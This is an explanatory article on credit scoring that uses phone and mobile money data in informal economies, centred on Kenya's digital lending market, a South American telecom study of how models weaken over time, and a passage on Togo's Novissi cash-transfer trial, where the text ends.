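# How credit scores built on phone and mobile money data fail in informal economies

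## How phone data become a loan decision

Digital credit is lending by mobile phone. A customer requests a loan by phone, software approves or rejects it almost at once, and the money goes into an account tied to the phone number. The customer repays the same way, usually within a month. The loans are small. *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies* (Robinson, Park and Blumenstock, 2022), a review of eight studies, puts the average loan on M-Shwari, Kenya's best-known digital credit product, at about $40 to $50.

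Many applicants have no record with a bank, so lenders score them on alternative data, which means any records other than a formal credit history. These include records of calls, airtime purchases, text messages and, above all, mobile money. A mobile money account is tied to a phone number and lets a person send, receive and store money without a bank. M-Pesa, which the phone company Safaricom launched in 2007, is the largest such service in Kenya.

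The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one nobody can observe. A lender wants to know whether a person with irregular income will be able and willing to repay next month, but has to judge from a list of past transactions. Lending on that list works only as long as the transactions continue to predict repayment, including in months when somebody falls ill or the rains fail.

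### Why borrowers have no file

Banks rely on credit histories when deciding whether to lend, and those histories come mostly from earlier formal loans. Gubbins and Totolo report in *Digital Credit in Kenya* that in 2009 only one in ten Kenyan phone owners had ever borrowed from a bank or another formal lender. Half had borrowed informally, from friends, family, an employer, a shopkeeper or a savings group. Informal lenders rarely report to a credit reference bureau, a licensed company that collects and sells repayment records, so a woman can repay her savings group for twenty years and still have no credit history that a bank can see.

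Having a loan officer interview each borrower to build a credit file would also cost a bank more than it earns on a small loan. M-Shwari's fee is 7.5% for 30 days, or about $3.40 on a $45 loan.

Even the people who earn this income find it hard to describe. For *Kenya Financial Diaries* (Zollmann, 2014), field researchers visited 298 low-income households every two weeks for about a year in 2012 and 2013 and recorded every transaction. The median household had ten sources of income, or five without counting gifts and remittances from friends and family. The standard deviation of its monthly income was 55% of the average. For a household averaging KSh 10,000 a month, months of KSh 4,500 and KSh 15,500 are therefore both ordinary, which makes the income far less steady than a salary. The 55% is a rough guide, because Zollmann chose the households for variety rather than as a representative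 sample, and the data are old.

Spending is also irregular. A term's secondary school fees could come to KSh 10,000, more than four times the median monthly income per person. Households had little cash for emergencies. The median household could use only about 10% of its financial assets immediately, and kept about 9% of its savings in formal institutions. Some people delayed treatment for malaria and other infections because they lacked sums of less than KSh 500. *Shocks that affected households by location in Kenya* (Mumanyi, 2025) summarises a 2024 national survey in which health shocks were still the most common in both urban and rural areas. Lost income was also a major shock in towns, as were crop failure and livestock disease in rural areas.

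One finding from the diaries strongly supports using transaction records. When the researchers first asked, 18% of households named farming as their main source of income and 8% named gifts and remittances. The recorded cash flows showed that farming was the main source for 8% and gifts for 27%. A loan officer relying on a questionnaire would also have misjudged where households got their money. Mobile money also reaches people whom banks do not. The Central Bank of Kenya's *2024 FinAccess Household Survey Main Report* (2024) calls it "the equalizer in access to financial services".

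### One loan, step by step

When a vegetable seller in Nairobi installs a lending app and asks for KSh 2,000, the app first requests permission to read the data on her phone. Gubbins and Totolo describe how Tala and Branch, two Silicon Valley lenders that entered Kenya in the mid-2010s, obtained call logs, locations, social network data and contact lists this way. Her text messages are more useful, because M-Pesa sends an alert after every transaction and the app can rebuild her account statement from the alerts. For *Risk, Data, Alignment*, Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026) did nine months of fieldwork among Nairobi's credit scoring teams in 2025, and many of the people they met regarded these messages as the gold standard. A bank that lends together with the phone company doesn't need to collect data from the borrower's phone. M-Shwari, which Safaricom and the Commercial Bank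 of Africa launched in 2012, used Safaricom's own call and airtime records.

Software then turns each message into a row with a date, an amount, a counterparty and a category. People supply the categories. One Silicon Valley start-up sent 50,000 messages to a local annotator, who added "sports betting" and "food" to the client's generic list. A product lead at a bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues that the rebuilt statements are "not 100% accurate", and an engineer who had worked for a large phone company warned of numbers with six or seven successive users. An applicant's phone history may therefore include records from the number's previous users.

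The lender uses the rows to compute features, the numbers that go into the model. These might include money in last month, money in the month before, the spread of outgoings and the share that goes on betting. Hundreds are possible, though the Nairobi teams usually aim for fewer than 20. Total turnover is an obvious candidate, but it overstates what a household earns when the same money keeps going in and coming out again. That is how Zollmann's median household passed the equivalent of 128% of its income through savings groups, accounts and other financial devices.

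The model's builders also need a label, which is the outcome they train the model to predict. Here it is usually whether an earlier loan was overdue by a chosen number of days. A borrower who pays 100 days late counts as a defaulter under a 90-day label but as a good customer under a 120-day one. With a 120-day label, a lender also has to wait at least four months before this month's bad loans show up in its labels. A new lender has no labels. Bureau records fill some of the gap, and for the rest, experienced credit officers write a scorecard by hand, with points for traits they believe go with repayment. One consultant described this to Mwesigwa and colleagues as "guesswork, but expert guesswork."

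With features and labels in hand, a data scientist fits the model. At one large Kenyan bank this means logistic regression with binning: cut each feature into ranges, give each range a weight, and add up the weights that apply to the applicant. In symbols,

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

where p is the estimated chance of default, each x is 1 if the applicant falls in a particular range and 0 if not, and the b's are the weights that best fit past loans. Solving for p, or converting it into points, gives the score.

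The lender compares the score with a cut-off. If the vegetable seller passes, the lender then decides how much to lend. A data scientist at one bank said its final score was 85% bureau score and 15% the bank's own score. The bank then checks affordability, so a customer who can afford KSh 1,500 gets a loan of KSh 1,000. Moonshot, the pseudonym that Mwesigwa and colleagues give to the largest start-up they followed, prefers adjusting the loan size to simply approving or rejecting applicants. If two applicants could each afford a loan of KSh 20,000, the one with something doubtful in the record starts with a smaller loan and qualifies for larger ones by behaving well.

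Say the seller borrows KSh 1,000. On M-Shwari's terms, she owes KSh 1,075 after 30 days. If she is late, she gets a 30-day extension with a second 7.5% fee. Some lenders take overdue money directly from the borrower's mobile money account, as Kutchova does in Malawi. If an M-Shwari loan is still unpaid after 120 days, M-Shwari reports the borrower to a credit bureau, where other lenders can see the default. This is commonly called blacklisting. Someone else may then use the listing as a feature or a label in their own model.

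### First loans and repeat loans

Application scoring estimates the risk of a person who has never borrowed from the lender, while behavioural scoring estimates the risk of a returning customer, largely from how earlier loans went. Application scoring is much harder, as Moonshot found early on. Its first application model used only total flows over the past six months and something like the spread of outgoings. The team assumed that people with very high cash flow, on the order of KSh 1.5 million, would repay a loan of KSh 500. One team member recalls that borrowers repaid about 20% of the loans.

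He thought such people do not mind small penalties, borrow from five or six lenders at once, and decide for themselves whom to pay first. This is one man's retrospective account of a small experiment, but it fits the small sums involved, since turnover gives some indication of whether a person can pay KSh 500 but almost none of whether they will bother to.

Behavioural models have better evidence of a customer's willingness to repay, because they use the customer's repayment record with the same lender. But repaying five loans in five decent months is weak evidence that the customer could repay in a month with a hospital bill.

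### The break-even rule

How much risk can a lender accept? Let f be the fee and L the loss when a borrower defaults, both as shares of the loan, and let p be the chance of default. On every shilling lent, the lender earns f with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. Lending pays on average if

(1 − p)f − pL > 0, which rearranges to p < f / (f + L).

If the fee is 10% and the lender recovers nothing from defaulters, the limit is 0.10 / 1.10, or 9.1%, because the loss on one default equals the fees from ten repaid loans. M-Shwari's 7.5% fee gives a limit of 7.0%. If the lender recovers half of each bad loan, L falls to 0.5 and the limit with a 10% fee rises to 16.7%.

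Real lenders also pay for capital, staff and software, which lowers the limit, but repeat business raises it. If a customer who repays brings in later profits worth V, again as a share of the first loan, then f + V replaces f in the formula, and a lender may sensibly lose money on first loans to find the customers worth keeping. Late fees raise the limit further. Kutchova charged 10% for 15 days and had a default rate of 15%, well above 9.1%, but Robinson and colleagues report that it was profitable because so many borrowers paid late. It charged another 12.5% for each 15 days of lateness, up to three times. A borrower who pays the original fee and one late fee has paid 22.5%, which raises the limit to about 18%.

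The rule doesn't account for the borrower's welfare. Two people with the same p get the same decision, even if one will repay from a good week's sales and the other by keeping a child home from school. If a borrower spends the loan on malaria treatment and never repays it, the rule counts only the lender's loss of L. When late fees are included, a customer who struggles and pays three weeks late can be more profitable than one who pays on time.

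### Testing a score

The usual test of a scoring model is its AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Bankers often quote the Gini instead, which is 2 × AUC − 1, so an AUC of 0.70 is a Gini of 0.40.

Both measure only ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual default rates. If a calibrated model gives a group of people a 10% chance of default, about 10% of them do default. The break-even rule needs calibration because it compares p itself with a fixed number. A model can rank borrowers correctly even when its predicted default rates are wrong. Suppose a model sorts 200 borrowers into a safer hundred and a riskier hundred, and then a drought doubles the default rate in each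 group.

| | Normal year | Drought year |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults in the safer hundred | 5 | 10 |
| Defaults in the riskier hundred | 20 | 40 |
| AUC | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Profit per KSh 100 lent to the safer hundred (10% fee, total loss) | +4.5 | −1.0 |

The AUC rises, so a team that tracked only AUC would think the model had improved slightly in a year when the lender lost money even on its best customers.

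In practice the lender would not have the whole table. It would refuse the riskier hundred, whose 20% default rate is far over the limit, and never learn whether they would have repaid. This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes exist only for people who got a loan. If the model is wrong about the people it rejects, ordinary lending will not reveal the mistake. The remedy is to lend to some of them anyway, which costs money. Lending KSh 500 to each of the riskier hundred would, in the normal year, bring in KSh 4,000 in fees and lose KSh 10,000 in defaults.

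### Goodhart's law and four kinds of failure

The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. He had monetary policy in mind, but people now apply the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, to school exams, hospital waiting times and machine learning. This idea covers only some of the ways a credit score can fail. The broader term "proxy failure" covers any case in which a proxy stops tracking what it stands for, or never tracked the part that matters.

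The relation between phone use and repayment can change over time without anyone trying to fool the model. Suppose a model gives higher scores for large weekly airtime purchases because steady traders made them in the training data. If the phone company then introduces a cheap monthly bundle, those purchases shrink for everyone and the model's weight on them is out of date. This is called drift, and retraining on newer loans can correct it, provided that repayment data on those loans arrive before the losses.

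A shock is harder to handle because it can move the proxy and repayment in opposite directions. Zollmann studied the household of a farmer and carpenter she calls George. Contributions from his friends and family rose sharply in June and July 2013, while his wife was ill and then died. If such money arrives by phone, a model that counts inflows will rate the worst two months of the year among the best, even though the records are accurate.

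Goodhart's law describes the case in which borrowers change their behaviour to raise the score. The bank data scientist who described the 85% and 15% split also said that customers can learn that a busy account earns a higher limit, so the bank caps how much activity alone can raise it. Moonshot's team looks for cruder signs of manipulation, such as one handset used for 20 applications in ten days under four phone numbers. A trader who puts her takings through M-Pesa because she has heard it helps is doing nothing wrong, but her turnover no longer means what it did in the training data.

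Finally, the label may omit something important, and even a model that predicts the label perfectly will then miss it. Days overdue measure whether the loan was repaid, so a household that eats less to stay current counts as a success. More data and more frequent retraining can improve predictions of the label but cannot correct what it omits, so any repair has to start with the choice of label.

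### The size of Kenya's market

Lenders now make millions of these decisions. Kenya had 252 licensed non-bank digital lenders in mid-July 2026, according to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026), and 281 by 1 October, according to Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026). More than 900 firms have applied for a licence since March 2022. The central bank started licensing after complaints about high costs, rough debt collection and abuse of personal data. Its reviews focus on business models, consumer protection and the fitness of owners and managers. The July release does not mention tests of scoring models.

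The loan book of Kenya's digital lenders has been doubling every year. It grew from KSh 55.2 billion in December 2024 to KSh 110.1 billion in December 2025, according to the central bank's annual supervision report, cited in Capital FM's *CBK* (2026). It also doubled between June 2025, when it was KSh 76.8 billion (Sacco Review, *Digital lenders overtake microfinance banks with ksh 76.8bn in June 2025*), and June 2026, when it reached KSh 153.8 billion, about $1.18 billion (The Rio Times, *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year*, 2026). Part of this growth is probably existing lenders entering the statistics as they receive a licence. The central bank also publishes totals for loans "granted", which were KSh 150.56 billion as of May 2026 and KSh 165.1 billion as of August. These totals are so close to the outstanding balance that they seem to count open loans rather than everything these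 firms have ever lent.

Active loan accounts averaged 6.74 million in December 2025, up 71% in a year. Business Daily's *Average digital loan jumps to Sh16,341 as more Kenyans borrow for food* reports a 17.4% rise in the average loan over the same year, but Capital FM called the average broadly unchanged. Dividing the loan book by the number of accounts gives about KSh 16,300, which supports Business Daily's figure of KSh 16,341.

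None of these totals includes the banks' own phone lending, which is larger. KCB, one of the biggest banks, pays out about KSh 1.5 billion in mobile loans a day (Amadala, 2026, *KCB rides on data to disburse digital loans worth Sh1.5 billion daily*). At that rate, KCB lends as much in less than four months as all the licensed digital lenders together had outstanding in August.

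## A South American telecom: predictions that weakened over time

*Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2019), first posted online in 2015, is the basis for much of the later work on phone-based scoring. It tested whether past phone use predicted which of 7,068 customers of a telecom in an unnamed South American country would later pay their phone bills. The data now look dated because they cover calls and text messages but not mobile money. But the study also tested its predictions on customers who joined later, which many scoring papers don't do, and found that they were noticeably less accurate for that group.

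### The telecom's experiment

The telecom wanted to move prepaid customers, who buy airtime before using it, onto postpaid plans, which bill them afterwards. A postpaid plan is a small rolling loan, here about $30 a month. Only 34% of adults in the country had a bank account, while 89% of households had a mobile phone. The company phoned selected customers, switched those who accepted to its cheapest plan and recorded who paid. If a bill was more than 15 days overdue, it cancelled the service and reported the customer to the credit bureau. Björkegren and Grissen treated this as default, the outcome they tried to predict, and 11% of the customers defaulted.

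The company was lax about whom it accepted because it wanted to learn how risky different kinds of customer were. Of the 7,068 customers, 15% had no bureau record and 41% had close to the worst possible bureau score. The company therefore gave credit to many people whom an ordinary lender would have refused, which greatly reduces the problem of selective labels. Some selection remained, because the company picked people who used their phones more than average and customers had to accept the offer. The researchers never obtained the company's exact selection rule.

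Grissen, one of the two authors, worked at the time for the Entrepreneurial Finance Lab, a company that builds alternative credit scores and had found the telecom partner. Grissen therefore had a commercial interest in a good result, which makes the authors' frank reporting of the later test more persuasive.

### From calls to features

The record of each call or text included the time, the duration, an identifier for the other party and the phone tower. The median customer had 16 weeks of records before the switch, with 26 calls and 24 texts a week. Björkegren and Grissen used only records from before the switch, because people tend to change how they call after they default.

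They built the features in three steps. First, they listed every event with its characteristics, for example a four-minute call at seven on a Tuesday morning through a tower near the market. Next, they counted events by characteristic, which gave series such as calls per day or minutes spent with each contact. Finally, they summarised every series with statistics such as its median, spread, trend and strongest repeating pattern. This produced about 5,500 features, of which about 4,000 measured variation. The table gives one of the stronger features of each kind.

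| Kind of feature | Example | What it might stand for | Correlation with repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Gap between a heavy and a typical day of texting | How steadily a person manages spending | −0.10 |
| Slope | Trend in daily calls made | Whether spending is growing or shrinking | +0.13 |
| Periodicity | Strength of the main rhythm in daily texts, relative to all other rhythms | When income arrives: monthly for a salary, on market days for a trader | −0.16 |
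| Mobility | Number of places where the person regularly uses the phone | Employment | +0.10 |

Björkegren and Grissen chose features with a plausible link to repayment, partly because they expected these to stay reliable longer than features found by a blind search. They also left out features that depended on who a person's contacts were, because they were reluctant to let someone's friends affect their chance of getting a loan.

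All these correlations are weak. Even the strongest accounts for less than 3% of the variation in repayment, although the best single item in the bureau files had a correlation of only 0.07. The result for periodicity is also a little surprising, because customers whose texting had one dominant rhythm repaid less often. The researchers had reasoned that a monthly rhythm suggests a salary, and one would expect salaried people to pay their bills. The dominant rhythm need not be monthly, so the reasoning about salaries may still be right. But anyone who had written a scorecard by hand from that reasoning could easily have given points for a pattern associated with lower repayment.

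### Results within one period

Björkegren and Grissen fitted two standard models. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, here 500, each grown on a random part of the data. A stepwise logistic regression uses the scoring equation from the previous section, and software adds and drops features as long as the fit improves enough to justify the complexity. To test the models, they split the customers at random into five groups and predicted the outcomes in each group using models trained on the other four.

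Using phone data, the random forest reached an AUC of 0.71 and the regression 0.76. The same methods applied to the bureau files reached 0.52 and 0.57, not much better than guessing. The phone models worked as well for the 1,025 customers without a bureau file as for everyone else, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.77. This was the study's most important result for financial inclusion, because a bureau cannot score these people.

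The bureau's scores were easy to beat, however, because only 16% of the customers had three or more institutions reporting on them, and the bureau had set the weights in its summary score by judgement rather than by fitting them to data. Published AUCs for conventional scoring in richer or better documented settings range from 0.50 to 0.79, so the phone models did about as well as ordinary credit scoring does elsewhere.

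Björkegren and Grissen estimated how much this would help a lender, using the most conservative of their phone models, a version described below with an AUC of 0.62. The riskiest fifth of customers on this model defaulted 2.8 times as often as the safest fifth. Among people with bureau files, a lender that accepted the safer half would have had a default rate of 9.7% using the bureau's ranking and 8.3% using the phone ranking. With a 10% fee, the break-even default rate from the previous section is 9.1%, so switching to the phone ranking would turn a small loss into a small profit. People with no bureau file whose phone scores matched those of the safer half defaulted 6.6% of the time.

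### Results on later customers

A lender trains a model on past customers and uses it on future ones. Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets doesn't imitate this, because people who joined in the same week end up in both sets. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* that mixing periods uses future data to predict the past and inflates the results. They think researchers neglected the problem mainly because the best-known public credit datasets had no dates.

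Björkegren and Grissen knew when each customer had switched, so they split the customers at the median switching date, trained their model on the earlier half and tested it on the later half. They also split the phone records by time, taking features for the earlier customers from the first part and features for the later customers from the second.

| Model | AUC, same period | AUC, later period |
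|---|---|---|
| Bureau data, random forest | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Bureau data, logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Phone data, random forest | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Phone data, logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Phone data, within-week random forest | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Phone data, within-week regression | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The ordinary phone-based forest lost more than a third of its advantage over chance, and the logistic regression lost almost two thirds. A lender choosing by the same-period test would have picked the regression, which did worse than the forest on later customers. The bureau models' accuracy barely changed, but it was already close to chance. (Björkegren and Grissen give 0.55 to 0.58 for these models in their discussion but 0.51 and 0.55 in their table of results.) All the phone models still did better than the bureau models.

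According to the researchers, the predictions weakened because ordinary models confuse differences between people with differences between weeks. Suppose 100 customers switch plans in a good week and 5 of them default, while another 100 switch in a bad week, perhaps one when wages came late, and 20 default. A feature that records only the week of the switch then gets an AUC of 0.67 under a random split, because it rates everyone from the bad week as riskier. Among customers who switch in any single future week, its AUC is exactly 0.5.

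None of the features was a date, but some may have indirectly reflected when a customer switched. Customers had roughly three to four months of records. If the records began on the same day for everyone, people who switched later had longer histories, and the measured strength of a rhythm depends on the length of the history. This explanation is a guess, but it is consistent with the ordinary random forest, in which all of the 15 most influential features measured how strong one rhythm was relative to the others. Björkegren and Grissen concluded that some of these patterns did relate to repayment, while others were artefacts of the data.

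### Learning only from people scored in the same week

Their remedy was to make the model learn only from differences among people who switched in the same week. In the regression version, each week gets its own constant:

yᵢ = a_w + b₁x₁ᵢ + … + bₖxₖᵢ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if customer i repaid and 0 if not, a_w is the constant for the week w in which the customer switched, the x's are the customer's features, and eᵢ is what the equation leaves unexplained. The constants account for differences in repayment between weeks, so the b's reflect only differences among customers who switched in the same week. In the example above, the feature that reveals the week has the same value for everyone in a given week, so it can't explain any of those differences and drops out.

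A difficulty arises when the model has to score somebody new, because nobody knows the constant for a week that hasn't happened yet. Björkegren and Grissen used the average of the past constants, weighted by the share of customers who switched in each week:

ā = Σ s_w a_w

where s_w is the share for week w. The random forest version follows the same logic. They trained a separate forest on each past week, had every forest score the new customer, and averaged the scores with the same weights. A lender could also give recent weeks more weight.

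The within-week forest scored 0.62 in the same-period test and 0.64 on later customers, so its same-period result was a fair guide to later performance. The within-week regression fell from 0.63 to 0.59, the same as the ordinary regression on later customers. The within-week forest predicted later customers barely more accurately than the ordinary forest, at 0.64 against 0.63. The remedy's main effect was to remove most of the false accuracy from the same-period test, which still helps a lender decide how far to trust a new score.

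The remedy does not improve calibration. Every new applicant gets the same ā, which sets the general level of predicted repayment but does not change how the regression ranks applicants. That level is accurate only if the coming weeks resemble the average of the past ones, and a drought or a round of layoffs would make it wrong.

"Within-week" is also too narrow a description. When few customers had switched in a week, Björkegren and Grissen merged it with neighbouring weeks. Their supplement shows that the forest version trained on the whole sample consisted of only four forests, each covering about 1,800 customers on average. Shocks that came and went inside one of those four groups stayed in the training data.

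### How much of the fall was drift?

The fall from 0.76 to 0.60 is large, but the later test differed in more than the period it covered. The models trained on half of the customers instead of four fifths. They also had about half as much phone history per person, and eight weeks is too short to show a monthly pattern. Some of the lost accuracy must come from having less information.

Other results help show how large these effects are. When Björkegren and Grissen raised the share of customers used for training from 80% to 90%, the same-period AUCs of the ordinary phone models rose by only about 0.005. Cutting the share to 50% would lower the AUCs by more than that, but probably not by enough to explain the forest's fall of 0.08, let alone the regression's fall of 0.16. They also thinned out the phone records, and accuracy held up until the remaining activity was equivalent to spending about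 $1 a month. But thinning keeps the full 16 weeks, so it doesn't show how much a shorter history reduces accuracy. The within-week forest is better evidence, because it had the same disadvantages in the later test and did not get worse.

A cleaner design would have repeated the same-period test with the shortened records and compared that result with the later one, so that any difference would have been due to time alone. The published tables don't include this comparison.

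Björkegren and Grissen also tested only one later period, and they call the test a "rough check". The later half held about 3,500 customers. If 11% of them defaulted, there were about 380 defaulters, so few that the standard error of an AUC near 0.63 is about 0.016. Chance could easily explain the gap of 0.01 between the two forests, but the regression's fall is far too big for that. The study therefore gives good reason to think that the same-period figures of 0.71 and 0.76 were too high, and that a realistic figure for new customers was around 0.6. It can't show how fast such a model loses accuracy, or whether the next six months would have looked the same. The telecom went on to introduce a scoring system with similar data and methods, so it presumably thought 0.6 was good enough to make money.

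### A single household's bad month

Comparing customers who switched plans in the same week removes only the effects they share. Imagine a customer whose child falls ill a month before she switches. She calls her relatives more, stops calling her suppliers and spends several days near a hospital. Nobody else in her week shares these changes, so they remain in the training data as if they were lasting traits. Björkegren and Grissen point out that this is sometimes useful, because recent behaviour can show that a person will repay a particular loan even if she isn't reliable in general. But it can also make a reliable person look risky, and this customer's score may stay low after her child has recovered.

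If the child falls ill after the switch, none of the model's features can reflect the illness. She pays late, and the training data then label her ordinary calling habits as a defaulter's. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, which describes a trial with a digital lender in sub-Saharan Africa, attributes many defaults to temporary shocks beyond the borrower's control rather than to strategic behaviour. To the extent that this is true, default labels partly reflect bad luck that came after the lender computed the score, which more phone data will not help to predict.

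A common shock can also distort the model if it affects people unequally. Suppose a drought raises default by 20 percentage points among farmers and by 2 points among shopkeepers. The weekly constant removes the average effect but leaves the 18-point gap between the two groups. The model would then associate rural calling patterns with unreliable borrowers and give farmers lower scores even in the next good season.

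### Moving a score to another country

*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) still cites the telecom study as evidence that phone records predict "microloan repayment", and calls its method "directly portable" to East Africa. But the customers in the telecom study were paying phone bills, and could lose their plan if they didn't pay. Björkegren and Grissen argue that phone-based loans resemble this kind of credit, since a lender can also report defaulters to a bureau and may be able to take money from their mobile accounts. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether a model built in one place would work in another.

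Skyler Speakman of IBM Research Africa worked on this problem for lenders entering a new market, who have no repayment labels there and don't yet know what kind of people will borrow. Speakman's *Three Population Covariate Shift for Mobile Phone-based Credit Scoring* uses data on three groups: all phone users in the old market, those among them who chose to borrow, and all phone users in the new market. From these, the method estimates the makeup of a fourth group, the future borrowers in the new market. In the simplest case, if young traders are twice as common among phone users in the new market and just as keen to borrow as in the old one, each old loan to a young trader should count double in training.

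The reweighting corrects for a different mix of people, but it still assumes that people with identical records are equally likely to repay in either country. A lender can only check that assumption after making loans. *Mobile Phone Usage Data for Credit Scoring* (2020) reports that earlier work by Speakman and colleagues cut default rates by 55% while offering credit to a million customers whose limit was zero under the bank's old model. The bank could not have had repayment records for those customers when the team built the score, so any improvement for them was at first a prediction.

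In *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, Coston, Ramamurthy, Speakman and colleagues (2019) tested how well a credit model trained in one East African country worked in another. Their data imitated a real lender's and covered six months of airtime use and mobile money sent and received. A logistic regression trained in the new country had an AUC of 0.658 there. A model trained in the other country had an AUC of 0.642 when used unchanged and 0.639 when reweighted to match the new population. Reweighting didn't help, but the unchanged model was only 0.016 below the locally trained one.

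Crossing a border therefore lowered the AUC by 0.016, about a tenth of what the South American regression lost within one country. This is possibly because six-month volumes of money and airtime are less detailed but more stable than thousands of measures of rhythm. Data modelled on a lender's records may also be tidier than the records themselves. The East African models also started from an AUC of only 0.66, close to where the telecom's models ended up. These figures don't show whether Coston and colleagues' rule of approving anyone with a predicted repayment chance above 75% would have approved the right number of people.

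### Fewer data, and later loans

A model with thousands of features may learn temporary patterns, so using fewer might make it more stable. A Rwandan study suggests that this need not reduce accuracy much. In *Effective credit scoring using limited mobile phone data*, Shema (2019) aimed to score people with less intrusive data, and Mwesigwa and colleagues summarise the finding as comparable performance from airtime recharges alone. This is a strong argument for privacy, because the lender doesn't need call logs, contacts or locations. The argument for stability is weaker, because a score built only on recharges has no other data to offset a change in recharge habits.

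Tests of airtime lending models can also mix past and future data. *Use of Machine Learning Techniques to Create a Credit Score Model* (Dushimimana, Wambui and colleagues, 2020) analysed three million airtime loans that the lender ComzAfrica made to 41,391 customers between January 2016 and April 2017. About 1% of the loans defaulted. When the researchers split the loans at random, their models were 99% accurate but caught almost no defaulters, since a model can reach that accuracy by predicting that everyone repays. The researchers then kept one summary record per customer, which made defaulters about half of the sample, and a random forest classified 82% of customers correctly. They acknowledged that a random split lets later loans predict earlier ones, and they reported a problem with time in all three of their test designs.

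Adding the month of the loan improved accuracy, and Dushimimana and colleagues suggested that incomes are seasonal. That may be true, but the data cover only 16 months, so each month from May to December occurs once, and a single bad August in 2016 can't be distinguished from a seasonal pattern. Using only each customer's last loan may have added to the problem. People who repay tend to keep borrowing until the data end, while defaulters may stop at any point, so the month of the last loan can indicate whether the customer repaid.

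Recent tests of credit models, phone-based or not, separate ranking from calibration more carefully. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports average AUCs between 0.61 and 0.66 across its settings, with no drop in AUC in a later period. But the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, worsened by almost 0.05 in that period. The models ranked people as well as before but gave them less accurate probabilities, much as in the drought example in the previous section.

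*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) tests loans from weeks later than all the training data and finds, much as Björkegren and Grissen did, that the stability a model gained from extra features was fragile once the training period ended. On a different set of loans spanning a crisis, giving the model information about the wider economy helped. The within-week method does the opposite and removes the state of the economy. Economic information could not be added to the first dataset because its publisher had not disclosed which country the loans came from. A Kenyan lender knows where its borrowers live and could readily add food prices or rainfall to its model, but the model could learn how a failed season affects repayment only if the lender's past loans covered one.

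## Togo: phone records that track poverty but miss changes in hardship

The telecom study's within-week method removes the effects that everybody shares in a given week, but it doesn't show whether phone records reflect a change in one household's circumstances. Researchers can rarely test this with loan data, because lenders seldom know who fell ill or lost work. A cash transfer trial in Togo, in West Africa, offers a better test because the researchers knew exactly whose income had risen and when.

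The trial involved a gain rather than a loss, and nobody took out a loan. But if phone records can't show that a household is better off than before, lenders have some reason to doubt that the records will show when it is worse off.

### The Novissi trial

In 2020 Togo's government and the charity GiveDirectly began paying cash to poor rural people to help them through the pandemic, under a programme called Novissi. The government had no register of poor households, so it used phone records to find them. To qualify, people had to be registered to vote in one of the country's 100 poorest cantons, which are small districts. They also had to live on less than $1.25 a day, as estimated by a model from their phone use.

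*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) covers the 49,083 eligible people who registered in the first three months. The researchers randomly assigned 27,673 of them to get money straight away, in five monthly payments of $15.50 for women and $13 for men. The other 21,410 received the same total from June 2021 and didn't know beforehand that it was coming.

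In May 2021, before the second group had received anything, interviewers phoned 24,294 of these people and completed 10,129 interviews. The researchers discarded the work of interviewers whose data looked unreliable, which left 9,511 interviews, only 39% of the numbers called, but the response rate did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The people who had received cash scored higher on food security, by 0.06 standard deviations, on mental health, by 0.07, and on how they rated their own economic status, by 0.04. These are small effects. A gain of 0.06 standard deviations moves somebody in the middle of the distribution from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The result for economic status is also shaky, because chance alone would produce an effect that large about 7% of the time. (J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, a plain-language summary of the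 trial, lists financial inclusion as a further gain, but the researchers' results table puts that effect at 0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero.)

The cash had no visible effect on the proxy means test, which roughly estimates what a household consumes from lasting things such as its housing and possessions. This is unsurprising, since few families could afford to rebuild a house on $15 a month.

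### Predicting welfare from phone use

With the participants' consent, the researchers obtained records from both of Togo's phone companies and computed 824 features covering calls, contacts, movement between phone towers and data use. They then trained gradient boosting models to predict survey answers from these features. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

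The researchers trained one set of models on a survey from September 2020, before the payments, and applied it to phone use during the payments, much as a lender applies an existing model to new applicants. They trained the other set on the May 2021 survey. With each set, they predicted the welfare of almost everyone in the trial and compared the average prediction for people who had received cash with the average for those still waiting. The table shows the results for the models trained on the May survey, which had the better chance of success.

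| Outcome | Effect of cash in the survey | Variation that phone data explained | Effect of cash in the phone-based predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food security | +0.064 | 0.8% | +0.005 |
| Mental health | +0.072 | 0.2% | +0.028 |
| Perceived economic status | +0.040 | 0.8% | +0.001 |
| Proxy means test (dollars a day) | +0.002 | 4.9% | −0.001 |

The models trained before the payments did no better, with estimates of −0.003 for food security and −0.013 for economic status, neither distinguishable from zero. They could not estimate mental health because the earlier survey had no questions about it.

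A phone-based estimate close to zero does not by itself contradict the survey, because both have sampling error. For food security, the gap between the two estimates in the table is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). The gap is borderline for mental health (p = 0.09), and the estimates for economic status are statistically compatible (p = 0.16). The trial therefore shows clearly that the phone-based method failed on food security, but it does not show that the method worked for the other two outcomes.

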